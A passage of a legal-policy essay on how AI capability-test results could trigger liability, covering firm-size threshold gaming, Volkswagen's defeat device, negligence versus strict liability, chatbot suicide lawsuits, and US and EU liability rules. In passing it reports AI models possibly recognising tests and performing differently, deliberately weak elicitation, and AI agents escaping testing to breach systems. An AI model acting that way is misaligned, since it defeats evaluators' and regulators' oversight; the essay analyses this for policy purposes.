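Better evidence on triggers that add burdens comes from outside AI. In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees takes on many labor duties, such as setting up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, forming a health and safety committee and sharing profits with its workers. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found far more with 49 employees than with 50. Of the firms with 49 employees,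 12% were the same size a year later, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52.

They estimated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor. The total loss came to 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Yet the immediate cost of hiring the fiftieth employee was about a fifth of the average worker's wage. Strict liability for a cyberattack could cost an AI developer far more, so the developer would have a much stronger reason to stay below a threshold.

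Garicano and colleagues doubted that firms were simply misreporting their size, partly because France had about one labor inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) compared the employee numbers on firms' tax returns with payroll records for each worker. The spike at 49 disappeared in the payroll records. The share of firms that declared too few employees jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees tended to leave out one, firms with 51 tended to leave out two, and so on.

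This weakens the 12% figure as evidence that firms really stopped hiring. It doesn't settle how much the duties cost, because Garicano and colleagues had obtained similar estimates from payroll data and relied mainly on a general shortage of larger firms rather than on the spike.

The misreporting also helped firms avoid works councils. The share of firms with a council rose from about 25% to 60% when the *declared* size passed 49. The law used a different headcount, but it was hard to calculate and wasn't public, so a union looking for firms without a council usually had only the declared one. A wrong headcount on the tax return carried no tax penalty, whereas errors in the payroll declarations could bring heavy fines. A capability score that a developer produces and reports itself is more like the headcount on the tax return than the payroll declarations.

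A threshold's effect on AI safety depends heavily on whether a developer responds by changing its model or only its report. A developer that leaves dangerous virology out of the training data to stay below a biology threshold has made its model safer, which is the law's purpose. The law could still do harm if the missing knowledge was mostly useful to doctors. If the developer only arranges a weaker test, the model the public gets is just as dangerous, but its score makes it look safer.

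French firms could also have split up, for example by turning one firm of 50 employees into two of 25. Garicano and colleagues found the same break at 50 among firms that belonged to no larger group, so splitting can't fully explain the break. An AI developer has more ways to split, because it can divide its company or divide a capability among several products. A law with a revenue threshold therefore has to count affiliated companies together, and one with a capability threshold has to test products in the combinations customers will use.

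### Volkswagen's software

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and turned the full pollution controls on only during them, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. AI models may also recognize tests and perform differently in them, even if nobody at the developer intended this.

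American carmakers and importers certify to the EPA that their vehicles meet emissions standards, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen's first affected cars were from the 2009 model year, but the EPA didn't issue its notice of violation until September 2015, after researchers at West Virginia University had measured emissions on the open road. The EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations* lists $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion.

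A penalty deters cheating only if the chance of getting caught is high enough. Let $G$ be the cost that a developer avoids with a false low score, $p$ the chance that somebody finds out, and $F$ the penalty. If a developer that gets caught has to pay the avoided cost as well as the penalty, cheating costs $p(G+F)$ on average and honesty costs $G$. Honesty is cheaper when

$$F > \frac{1-p}{p}\,G$$

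If crossing the threshold would cost a developer 50 million dollars and regulators catch one cheat in ten, the penalty must exceed 450 million dollars, on top of that cost, to deter cheating. With a fine of 1 million dollars, the current maximum in California, regulators would need to catch 98% of cheats. But if crossing the threshold only means filing a report that costs 100,000 dollars, the same fine is enough when regulators catch about one in ten. In practice, lawsuits and lost customers add to the penalty, so the fines and detection rates needed are lower than these figures. Still, a test that is secure enough to trigger a reporting duty may be far too easy to game once it triggers strict liability.

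### The advantage of not looking

Developers can avoid having to falsify test results by not testing at all, and Ramakrishnan argues that liability encourages this. Companies already have commercial reasons to avoid learning that a product is dangerous, since the news may damage their reputation. Lawsuits give them more reason, because a record of testing can help a victim prove that the product caused the injury. The record can also show that the company knew of the risk, which exposes it to punitive damages as well as compensation. A company that has found one worrying result may therefore prefer not to investigate further or tell anyone.

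Replacing negligence with strict liability would remove only part of the problem, in his view, because evidence that a company behaved badly would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. The change could also make things worse. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to let people download a model or to run it on its own servers, where it can log how people use it. After a cyberattack, victims will have more trouble proving that the attacker used the downloadable model, which gives the developer a reason to choose the riskier kind of release under either rule. Negligence counters that incentive because a careless choice of release can itself make the developer liable, and strict liability would remove this deterrent.

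A capability trigger would strengthen the incentive that worries Ramakrishnan. In an ordinary negligence case, a test result is only one piece of evidence, and a jury may not give it much weight. If a score of 50% triggers strict liability, one more round of testing that moves a model from 49% to 51% could cost the company more than any other experiment it runs.

Ramakrishnan's argument relies on incentives and on experience with toxic substances, and there is little direct evidence of how much liability reduces testing at AI companies. These companies also have reasons to test, because they can't sell a model for difficult work, or protect it from misuse, without knowing what it can do. Ramakrishnan concedes that testing can help in court too. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI over its chatbot, the company defended itself by citing thorough testing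 that its GPT-4o model had passed. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra was Critical, though no law tied damages to that announcement.

Legal duties can give developers another reason to run tests. Ramakrishnan observes that regulators can demand tests or order recalls from makers of cars, chemicals and consumer products, while AI developers face nothing comparable. State laws have narrowed this gap a little. California, for example, can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but a developer whose framework promises few tests can comply by running only those.

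Ramakrishnan also suggests penalties that legislatures could consider. A developer that wrongfully injured someone would pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm or had not hired credible outside investigators. After a catastrophe, the developer's directors and officers could be personally liable for failing to hire such investigators. He doubts that these penalties would be enough, partly because they come after the harm and a ruined company can't pay them. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks and must empower independent people to check that they do.

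A simpler remedy is a rule that covers every model unless its developer can rule out the ability. Untested models are then covered too, so developers gain nothing by skipping tests when a high score would bring burdens. A bill from the Future of Life Institute applies similar reasoning through an adverse inference, which would let a court hold missing evidence against a developer. Developers still decide how hard to test, however, so the rule has to require adequate testing, and somebody has to judge what is adequate.

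### Closing the other routes

The most direct answer to selective publication is to require developers to register each test before running it and to keep every result, including results from tests they abandon. Singh and colleagues made a similar request of Arena, asking it to publish every score permanently and limit how many private versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several unreleased versions and receive the scores privately.

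The records must also be hard to fake. French payroll records were reliable because they determined social security contributions and mistakes were expensive. An AI developer's computing bills might provide a similar check, since a large test uses a lot of chip time and a cloud provider keeps its own record of it. If the bill showed 40 days of testing and the log showed only 10, a regulator could ask about the other 30. But even complete records would not make up for a half-hearted test.

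Independent testers can choose harder exercises and decide when to stop, which makes favorable tests and deliberately weak elicitation less likely, though they know less about the model than its developer does. ARC Prize is independent, but OpenAI discovered how much the standard software was lowering GPT-5.6 Sol's score. OpenAI wanted a high score, but if a high score had made it liable for damages, it would have had a strong reason not to disclose the problem, and ARC Prize might have gone on reporting the lower score in good faith. A law that relies on outside testers therefore needs to make developers disclose the best setup they know of.

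Outside testers also need access, which developers now mostly grant voluntarily. Ramakrishnan warns that testers who publish unwelcome findings may lose it. He adds that former employees of the leading AI companies founded and staff many of the testing organizations, and that some of them probably still own shares in those companies. A legal right of access would solve the first problem, and banning testers from owning shares in the companies they test would help with the second.

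Keeping the test questions secret prevents developers from training on the answers. This matters most for a safe harbor, where developers want high scores. It helps much less with a trigger that adds burdens, because a developer doesn't need to see the questions to do badly. Secrecy also makes the tester harder to check, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns of the risks when private organizations hide some or all of how they evaluate models. Engineers could find the flaws in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the problems. A regulator could keep current questions secret and publish them after replacing them, so that a developer could at least contest an old result.

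Retesting guards against lucky results, because luck rarely repeats. If votes came in before a model's release, Arena now marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It also requires companies that offer an early version on the site to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release, and it removes the model if that turns out to be false. For a legal trigger, a regulator could test the model that customers use, without telling the developer when. The Environmental Protection Agency took a step in this direction a week after its first notice to Volkswagen, when it added screening for cheating software to its checks on carmakers, according to the agency. However, retesting with the same poor tools will usually repeat the first test's mistake.

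Protecting whistleblowers can help reveal why a company tested as it did, which records and retests can't show. An employee may know that managers cut a test short when the score approached the threshold, or decided not to test at all after a lawyer's warning. SB 53 already includes some whistleblower protections. But employees who own shares have a lot to lose from a scandal. There may also be nothing to report, because if everyone on a testing team knows that a score of 51% would cost the company millions, the team can stop at 49% without being ordered to.

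Outside testers face the same pressure if the developer hires them. There is good evidence from pollution auditing that changing who pays them helps. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In an experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues published in 2013, some plants were instead randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might repeat their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the pay alone mattered.

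A legislature could set up a similar fund for AI, with contributions from every large developer and a regulator to assign the testers. Such a fund would be particularly valuable for a safe harbor such as SB 813's, where an auditor's approval can protect a developer from lawsuits. *Liability rules and standards*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), raises the question of whether auditors should be liable to the public, as well as to their clients, for faulty audits. Such liability would discourage testers from being too lenient. It might also drive away the few qualified people, many of whom could earn more by working for the companies they test.

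## Test results as evidence of what a developer knew

A capability test can matter in court even if no statute names a threshold. In a negligence case, the jury decides whether the developer took reasonable care, which depends partly on what dangers the developer could foresee. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that the exact way an injury happens does not matter if the developer should have foreseen harm of that general kind. A developer whose model scores well on hacking tests should therefore expect someone to try building a worm with it, even if no test involved worms. But the score gives the developer no reason to expect that the model will misdiagnose a patient.

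A test result also helps a jury decide which precautions were reasonable. If testers find that a model can break into networks only when it runs code for many hours, limiting session length is an easy and obvious safeguard. A developer that learns of a danger may also have a duty to warn people. Warnings work best with professional users. A hospital, for example, can act on a warning that a model often gets children's drug doses wrong. Warning criminals that a model can help them hack would not prevent harm, so it is more useful to warn the makers of vulnerable software, who can fix the flaws before the model is released.

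### The developer that never looked

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, release equally dangerous models without a filter for attack code. Alder has a report on file showing that its model solved 60 of 100 hacking exercises. Birch never ran a hacking test. Criminals use each model to build a worm, and each worm does $5 million in damage.

The victims can use the report to show that Alder knew of the danger and released the model anyway, which may also win them punitive damages. But the report alone doesn't make Alder liable. If Alder had responded with a good filter and a criminal had still found a way around it, the same report would help show that the company took care.

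Birch's ignorance, even if it can truthfully testify to it, is not a defense, because negligence also covers risks that a defendant should have known about. Choi explains that the standard is objective, so a developer can't plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, though it doesn't have to keep up with cutting-edge research. Leading developers now routinely test for hacking ability, so Birch has a poor excuse if it is one of them and perhaps a better one if it is a small firm adapting someone else's model. Birch may also have had other warnings. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts could treat training compute as an indicator of foreseeable harm, and Alder may have published its result for a very similar model.

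The cost-benefit formula for negligence can help show when it is careless not to look. In the earlier example, a filter cost 1 million dollars, and leaving it out of a dangerous model added 2 million dollars of expected loss. Let $q$ be the chance, before any testing, that Birch's model is dangerous. Without a test, the cheaper policy costs 1 million dollars (always install the filter) or $2q$ million (never install it), counting harm to others. With a perfect test, Birch installs the filter only when the model needs it, at an average cost of $q$ million. In millions of dollars, the test is therefore worth

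$$\min(1, 2q) - q$$

If $q$ is 10%, the test is worth 100,000 dollars, so a reasonable company would run one that costs 50,000 dollars but not one that costs 200,000. The value peaks at 500,000 dollars when $q$ is 50%. At 90% it falls to 100,000 again, because by then Birch should install the filter even without a test. Real tests make mistakes, so they are worth less than this. Juries won't do this calculation, but it shows why the duty to test is strongest when a developer is most uncertain.

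Birch's victims must also show that its carelessness caused their loss. According to Ramakrishnan, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that this will often be too hard, because victims would have to show that a test the developer didn't run would have led it to prevent the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have relaxed similar requirements before. For example, when a company fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. Birch's victims could also argue that the careless act was releasing the model without a filter. Then they would only need to show that a filter would probably have stopped the worm.

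If all this succeeds, Birch owes the same compensation as Alder. But its victims have a harder case to prove, and punitive damages are less likely unless they can show that Birch avoided testing on purpose. The "should have known" standard therefore reduces the incentive to avoid testing but does not remove it.

Choi thinks another standard, customary care, may suit AI better while practices are changing quickly. Courts use it for doctors and lawyers, who are not liable if they follow an established custom of their profession, even a minority one. Under that standard, Birch might avoid liability if a respectable minority of developers also skipped hacking tests.

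### Internal warnings in the chatbot cases

The best-known early lawsuits over AI models concern chatbots and suicide, and the evidence in them is mostly about how the chatbots behave rather than what they can do. The cases still give some idea of how courts may use a developer's internal records.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her teenage son killed himself. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed but dismissed a claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes Conway's finding that the complaint was "replete with allegations that defendants were aware of the inherent risks". She held that releasing the chatbot had created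 a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control, and that Garcia had properly alleged a duty of care.

Google employees had allegedly worried that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's text, and in 2021 Google decided not to launch the model that preceded Character.AI. Conway ruled that this allegation could support an inference that Google had "actual knowledge", according to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog. The employees' stated concern was enough for that inference, without a test score or threshold. But a judge assumes at this stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and no jury weighed the evidence because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, according to Ramakrishnan.

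In the Raine family's suit against OpenAI, the parties dispute how good the company's testing was. According to Ramakrishnan, the complaint alleges that Sam Altman moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google's Gemini by one day, squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and overruled employees who wanted more time. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the model had passed its tests, including some on users' mental health. A related suit alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board while knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. None of these claims is a court finding, but they suggest that a passing score will protect a developer only to the extent that the jury trusts the test.

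### The dog that has bitten before

The law has an older rule under which knowledge of a danger changes the standard of liability. The keeper of a tiger is strictly liable if it mauls someone, because tigers are dangerous as a species. The keeper of a dog is traditionally liable only for carelessness until he learns that this dog is unusually dangerous. From then on he must pay for the harm its dangerous tendency causes, however carefully he kept it. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, applies the rule to keepers who know or have "reason to know" of the tendency. (Many states now have statutes that make owners pay even for a dog's first bite.)

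A capability trigger would work similarly, with a test result in place of the earlier bite. Checking the comparison against the five premises would show how far it holds.

A dog's earlier bite is more valid evidence than a test score because it happened in real life. It is also evidence that the dog tends to bite, which is what concerns the law, since almost any large dog is able to. A capability test measures ability, more like a test of the dog's jaw strength. The closest AI equivalent to an earlier bite is an incident such as the Hugging Face hack.

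The animal rule usefully limits a keeper's strict liability to harm from the tendency he knew about. By analogy, a developer whose model had an alarming result on a hacking test would be strictly liable for hacks but not for bad medical advice. But the tendency must also be abnormal for the animal's category. If every frontier model can hack, the ability isn't abnormal in any of them, and a better comparison is the tiger rule, which covers a whole class of animals without evidence about any particular one. A compute threshold covers a class of models in the same way.

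The comparison is weakest on resistance, because a person bitten by a dog can tell the neighbors, whereas a developer can keep its test results private. The wording of the rule also matters. Under the earlier *Restatement (Second)*, someone has "reason to know" a fact if he already has information from which a reasonable person would infer it, while "should know" can also include a duty to find out. A similar rule for AI based on "reason to know" would make Alder strictly liable but leave Birch liable only for negligence, which would strengthen the incentive not to test.

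Under the rule, a court can find that a keeper knew enough from a dog's growling and lunging, even if the dog had never bitten anyone. This is a precedent for using test results as evidence of what a developer knew, but it gives little support for changing the standard of liability at a fixed score such as 50%.

The burden falls on a keeper who can confine the dog. A developer that runs its model on its own servers has similar control, but one that lets people download the model has in effect given the dog away. The comparison is also weaker for the worm, which exists because a user asked for it, since most dogs don't take orders from strangers. It fits best when an agent escapes from its developer's own tests after earlier incidents of the same kind. Choi dislikes any comparison with wild animals because it draws attention away from the people who build the systems.

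### Could a score make a release abnormally dangerous?

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares the development of frontier AI with keeping a tiger or blasting with dynamite, which can hurt the neighbors even when everyone is careful. Courts decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous by weighing six factors from the *Restatement (Second)*, which Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, sets out and applies to AI. An activity need not satisfy all six, but one is usually not enough. Here they are for the release of a model that can write computer worms:

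| Factor | How it applies | What a high test score adds |
|---|---|---|
| High degree of risk of some harm | Depends on how many people attempt attacks and how good defenses are | Evidence of ability, but only partial evidence of risk |
| Likelihood that the harm will be great | Plausible, since worms can spread to millions of machines | Some support |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Disputed, and most plausible for downloadable models | Little, unless the test included the safeguards |
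| Activity not in common usage | Few companies train such models, but their number is growing | Nothing, and rivals' high scores would weaken this factor |
| Unsuitable location | Hard to apply to a release over the internet | Nothing |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Disputed, since defenders use the same ability | Points both ways |

Most courts start with the third factor, because negligence law can deal with a danger that care would remove. Judge Richard Posner did so in a 1990 case about a toxic chemical that leaked from a railroad car near Chicago. He wrote that abnormal danger is "a property not of substances, but of activities". The court refused to hold the manufacturer that shipped the chemical strictly liable, because careful handling could have prevented the leak.

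That remark is a problem for a capability trigger because a test score describes the model, which corresponds to the chemical. A developer could keep a model on secure servers, offer it only to vetted security teams, or post it for anyone to download. The score would be the same in all three cases, but the activities carry very different risks. So crossing a capability threshold can't by itself make a release abnormally dangerous, although it can strengthen the argument that a particular kind of release is.

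Reasonable care probably can't remove all the danger of wide access. Ramakrishnan cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested. People who download a model can also remove its safeguards. But reasonable care might mean not offering wide access at all.

Under the narrower test in the *Restatement (Third)*, the activity must pose a highly significant risk of physical harm even when *everyone* involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. A criminal who builds a worm isn't taking reasonable care, so the worm's victims would probably lose under this test. The *Restatement* similarly attributes the danger of guns to their improper use rather than to their sale. Victims of an agent that escaped during testing would have a better argument, provided they suffered physical harm.

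Henson would change the test for AI by dropping the factors on common usage and location. Her main example is a program that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. A 2019 study found that it favored white patients over sicker Black patients because it predicted the cost of patients' care instead of their need. Henson argues that doctors could not have removed this risk by being careful, which is probably true. But the researchers found the error by examining the program's results, so a careful developer might have found it too. The program is therefore a better example of negligent testing than of an unavoidable danger.

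### Strict liability or negligence

The moral case for strict liability is that a business that imposes an unusual risk on its neighbors for its own purposes should pay for the damage. The practical case is that victims have a hard time proving that a particular harm was foreseeable because, as Henson points out, developers themselves don't fully understand what their models can do.

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, applies this argument to the intrusions by OpenAI's agents. He counts at least four breaches and notes that OpenAI took almost a week to realize it was responsible for the one at Hugging Face. He would let courts hold the company hosting a model and the person using it jointly liable, so that a victim could collect the full amount from either. Under his proposal, juries would not have to understand the latest research to decide what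 care was reasonable. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine traditionally covers physical injury and property damage rather than financial loss or data theft. The intrusions are also an odd example of a danger that care can't remove, because by his own account OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards, and an ordinary jury might well call that careless.

Weil has a deeper objection to negligence, which Ramakrishnan quotes from a July 2026 manuscript. Courts ask whether a defendant took proper precautions during an activity, not whether it should have done the activity at all. If a model does something harmful that current science can't predict or prevent, then the developer didn't neglect any reasonable precaution and is not liable for negligence.

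Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be negligent. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A capability test could give a developer that knowledge about its model. He also found no case in which an AI developer argued that its model's dangerous misbehavior was impossible to predict or prevent. In each case, the developer claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. There have been few such cases, but the reply is persuasive, since a developer that called the misbehavior impossible to predict or prevent would be admitting that it released something it couldn't control.

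His main argument for negligence is again that strict liability discourages developers from giving models abilities that mostly benefit other people. Suppose 100,000 people ask a model about safe doses of a common medicine. Each answer is worth 20 dollars to the person who asked and earns the developer 1 dollar. One person uses the information to hurt himself, a loss of 500,000 dollars. The answers are worth 2 million dollars to users, but a strictly liable developer earns 100,000 dollars and pays out 500,000, so it trains the model to refuse. Under negligence, the developer pays only if answering was unreasonable, and the jury can consider the benefits to everyone else.

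Weil would keep strict liability and have the government subsidize the benefits. Ramakrishnan objects that even a generous general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to refuse to answer this particular question. Only a subsidy for each useful ability would change its decision, and he doubts that any agency could run one. A defender of strict liability can still ask why the injured person should bear the loss for everyone else's convenience.

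The argument from outside benefits is strongest for misuse, where the same answer helps many honest users and one criminal. It is weaker for a developer that tests a hacking agent inside its own company, because outsiders benefit less directly from any particular test and the developer controls the conditions. If courts extend strict liability to frontier AI, starting with internal testing of dangerous agents is more defensible than starting with public release.

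For very large disasters, strict liability can also give a developer a weaker reason to take care, because it can't lose more than it owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a company with $5 billion in assets that might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The table uses his figures and assumes that a court would accept the advanced measures as reasonable care. The last three columns show the cost of the safety measures plus the expected loss, in millions of dollars.

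| Safety measures | Cost (millions) | Chance of catastrophe | Developer, strict liability | Developer, negligence | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 50 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 200 | 400 |

A purely self-interested developer would choose the basic measures under strict liability and the advanced ones under negligence, where reasonable care frees it from paying. Negligence is therefore better in this example, but neither rule gets the developer to choose the comprehensive measures, which are best for everyone. If the court required those, the developer would go back to the basic ones and risk having to pay damages.

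Henson has a partial answer, modeled on the US law for nuclear power. Each company would buy insurance, and if one company's policy couldn't cover an accident, all the others would contribute up to a limit. Victims would be more likely to receive compensation, and companies would have a reason to watch one another. But a cap on liability would limit how much a careless company could lose.

Ramakrishnan accepts that strict liability has one real advantage, since it spares victims from paying for a costly investigation into the developer's conduct. He would give them much of that advantage through a malfunction doctrine within negligence law. A victim who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without any other evidence of carelessness. Courts already allow similar inferences. If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passerby, for instance,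 a jury can infer from the accident itself that somebody was careless.

He proposes defining a malfunction either as conduct by the model that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, or as a violation of a clear expectation of safety. A stronger version of the doctrine would make the developer prove that it had been careful. A developer that proved this would still pay nothing, and supporters of strict liability would object that the victim bears the loss.

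The doctrine would help people harmed by an escaped agent, or the family of someone a chatbot had urged toward suicide, whether or not the developer had run any tests. It would do little for the worm's victims, because the model did what its user asked. They would still have to show that the developer should have foreseen the misuse and guarded against it, and the developer's test results might be their best evidence.

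## Statutes and bills that tie liability to testing

Under ordinary negligence law, a jury decides how much weight to give a capability test. A legislature can instead set that weight in advance. It can even allow a lawsuit to end because of a test result, or merely because the developer ran tests, before a jury hears anything else.

### From evidence to immunity

Legislatures have roughly five options, listed here from weakest to strongest:

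| Legal effect | What happens in the lawsuit | What happens if the test was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible evidence | The jury weighs the result with everything else it hears | Other evidence can outweigh it |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes something, such as due care or a defect, unless the other side disproves it | The other side can correct the mistake if it can get the evidence and pay for experts |
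| Affirmative defense | A defendant that proves it met a condition wins, even if the victim proves carelessness | A careless developer escapes unless an exception applies |
| Strict liability | The developer pays for harm it caused, however careful it was | A careful developer pays because of a bad measurement |
| Immunity | The law rules out the claim | Nobody can correct the mistake, and the victim bears the loss |

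The order is only rough, since a broad affirmative defense can protect a developer almost as well as immunity does. But a test generally has to be more reliable the further down the table its legal effect is. Let $p$ be the chance that a result is right, $B$ the benefit of applying the legal effect when it is right, and $C$ the cost of applying it when it is wrong. On average, the effect does more good than harm when

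$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If a presumption is easy to rebut, a wrong test result might do only a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good, so the presumption is worthwhile if the result has more than a 20% chance of being right. Immunity that leaves thousands of people without compensation needs a more reliable test. A wrong result there might do nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, which raises the required chance of being right to 90%.

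Another problem with immunity is that it matters only after something has gone wrong. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test misjudges 10% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. It clears 810 safe models and 10 dangerous ones, so only 1.2% of the cleared models are dangerous. But if a dangerous model is 100 times as likely as a safe one to cause a disaster, those 10 models will cause about 55% of the disasters among cleared models, which means the test was wrong in more than half of the cases where immunity protects a developer.

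The same errors matter less under strict liability. The test flags 90 dangerous models and 90 safe ones, so half of its warnings are false alarms. But these safe models will cause only about 1% of the disasters among flagged models, so their developers will rarely have to pay damages, though they may have to buy expensive insurance.

### Testing as evidence of a defect

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, published two model bills for state legislatures. Under one of them, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, testing would count only as evidence. The bill would settle the argument over whether software is a product by making every "frontier AI model" a product and its developer the manufacturer. A victim would still have to prove a defect under the state's existing law.

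A court deciding whether a model was defective would consider how well people could understand and stop it, what safeguards it had against theft and misuse, and how well its developer had tested it. Good testing would include capability evaluations, attempts by independent experts to get around the safeguards, trials of the controls under realistic conditions, and new tests after major changes. No particular score would make a model defective or safe, so a developer couldn't protect itself with one lucky result below 50%. The victim could show that the testers had too little time or poor tools.

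The bill also addresses developers that would prefer to have no test results. It requires developers to keep their test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years after release. If a developer can't produce the records for the relevant period, the court may hold that against it on any point the records would have covered. Birch, the developer in the earlier example that never tested for hacking, would have no results to produce. Its victims could ask the court to infer that the model was dangerous, and could separately argue that the lack of testing counts toward finding the model defective.

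The bill applies to any harm that occurs after it takes effect, no matter when the developer released the model. The developer of an older model might therefore object that it lacks records it had no duty to keep at the time. The inference is optional, and a fair court would probably not draw it in that case.

Under the bill, complying with a regulation or an industry standard doesn't by itself defeat liability, which is close to the ordinary common-law rule. A developer therefore can't avoid liability merely by following a weak safety framework.

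### Could a court apply the capability definition?

The bill's capability threshold determines which models it covers, not who is liable. To qualify as a frontier AI model, a model must be able to perform tasks in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning. It must also be capable of causing death, substantial injury or illness, severe psychological harm, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure if it operated without meaningful human control. Models that their makers design and deploy for a single, well-defined task are exempt.

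There is also a compute threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, in square brackets so that each state can choose its own number, but it seems to have little effect. A company counts as a frontier developer if it has carried out a training run above that size *or* if it develops, maintains or controls a frontier AI model, and the liability rules apply only to frontier AI models. Any new liability therefore depends on whether the model has the listed capabilities, regardless of how much compute the company used.

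So almost everything depends on the capability definition, which doesn't specify what tools the model has, how likely the harm must be, or how hard testers must try to bring the ability out. A small chatbot could kill someone if a hospital let it control insulin pumps. Even without tools, a chatbot might encourage a vulnerable person to commit suicide, as families have alleged in lawsuits. If such cases count, nearly every general-purpose language model would meet the definition, including models that can run on a laptop.

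A court could therefore apply the definition in most cases, but only because it excludes so little. After a fatal accident, a plaintiff could point to the death as proof that the model was capable of causing one, without needing a benchmark. Someone who thinks that all general-purpose models should be products may be content with this. But the definition doesn't distinguish *frontier* models from others, and it might put a small company in the same position as OpenAI.

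A narrower definition, such as the ability to outperform expert virologists, would exclude more models, but it would also bring back the disputes over test setups, sampling error and uplift. A state could instead cover only models that meet both the compute threshold and the capability definition. This would spare small developers but miss dangerous models trained with less compute.

As for the Fit premise, the bill puts the burden mostly on those who can prevent the harm. Developers, distributors and deployers whose conduct helped cause an injury are jointly liable, so the victim can collect the full amount from any of them. The liable parties then divide the damages according to what each contributed and knew. A developer can't use contracts to make its customers pay its share. The institute's reason is that downstream companies often have little ability to test or repair a model someone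 else built.

Joint liability also protects victims when one defendant is bankrupt, though a solvent hospital might then have to pay a failed developer's share. A developer avoids liability if it proves that someone else altered the model in an unforeseeable way and that the alteration caused the harm. This defense doesn't cover changes that the developer should have known its release would make possible. A company that lets people download a model will therefore have trouble using the defense when someone removes the safeguards.

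The model that wrote the worm would probably count as a frontier model, but the businesses that the worm damaged might still not be compensated. The bill leaves existing product liability law in place, and that law seldom covers purely financial losses.

### Europe's presumptions

The European Union attaches stronger consequences to missing evidence. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for harm from a defective product even if they weren't careless. The person suing normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but several rules make this easier.

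Once a victim has presented a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

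These rules would work well against Alder, the developer with a worrying test report on file, because Alder would have to hand over the report or start the trial with a presumption against it. They work less well against Birch, which can truthfully say it has no such report. The American model bill handles Birch better because it requires developers to keep records of their testing, so having no records would itself breach the requirement.

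Birch would still have trouble using one of the directive's defenses, which lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. As in negligence law, Birch's own ignorance is no excuse, because the standard is what anyone could have discovered.

Capability tests might also affect liability through the presumption about safety rules. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them. If a court treats this requirement as a mandatory product safety rule, a provider that skipped the evaluation would face a presumption of defect. This argument is uncertain because the duty concerns the provider's conduct, and a badly tested model may still be safe.

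Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so the businesses in the worm example get nothing. It compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and damage to data they don't use for work at all. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, they can sue the importer or the manufacturer's representative in Europe.

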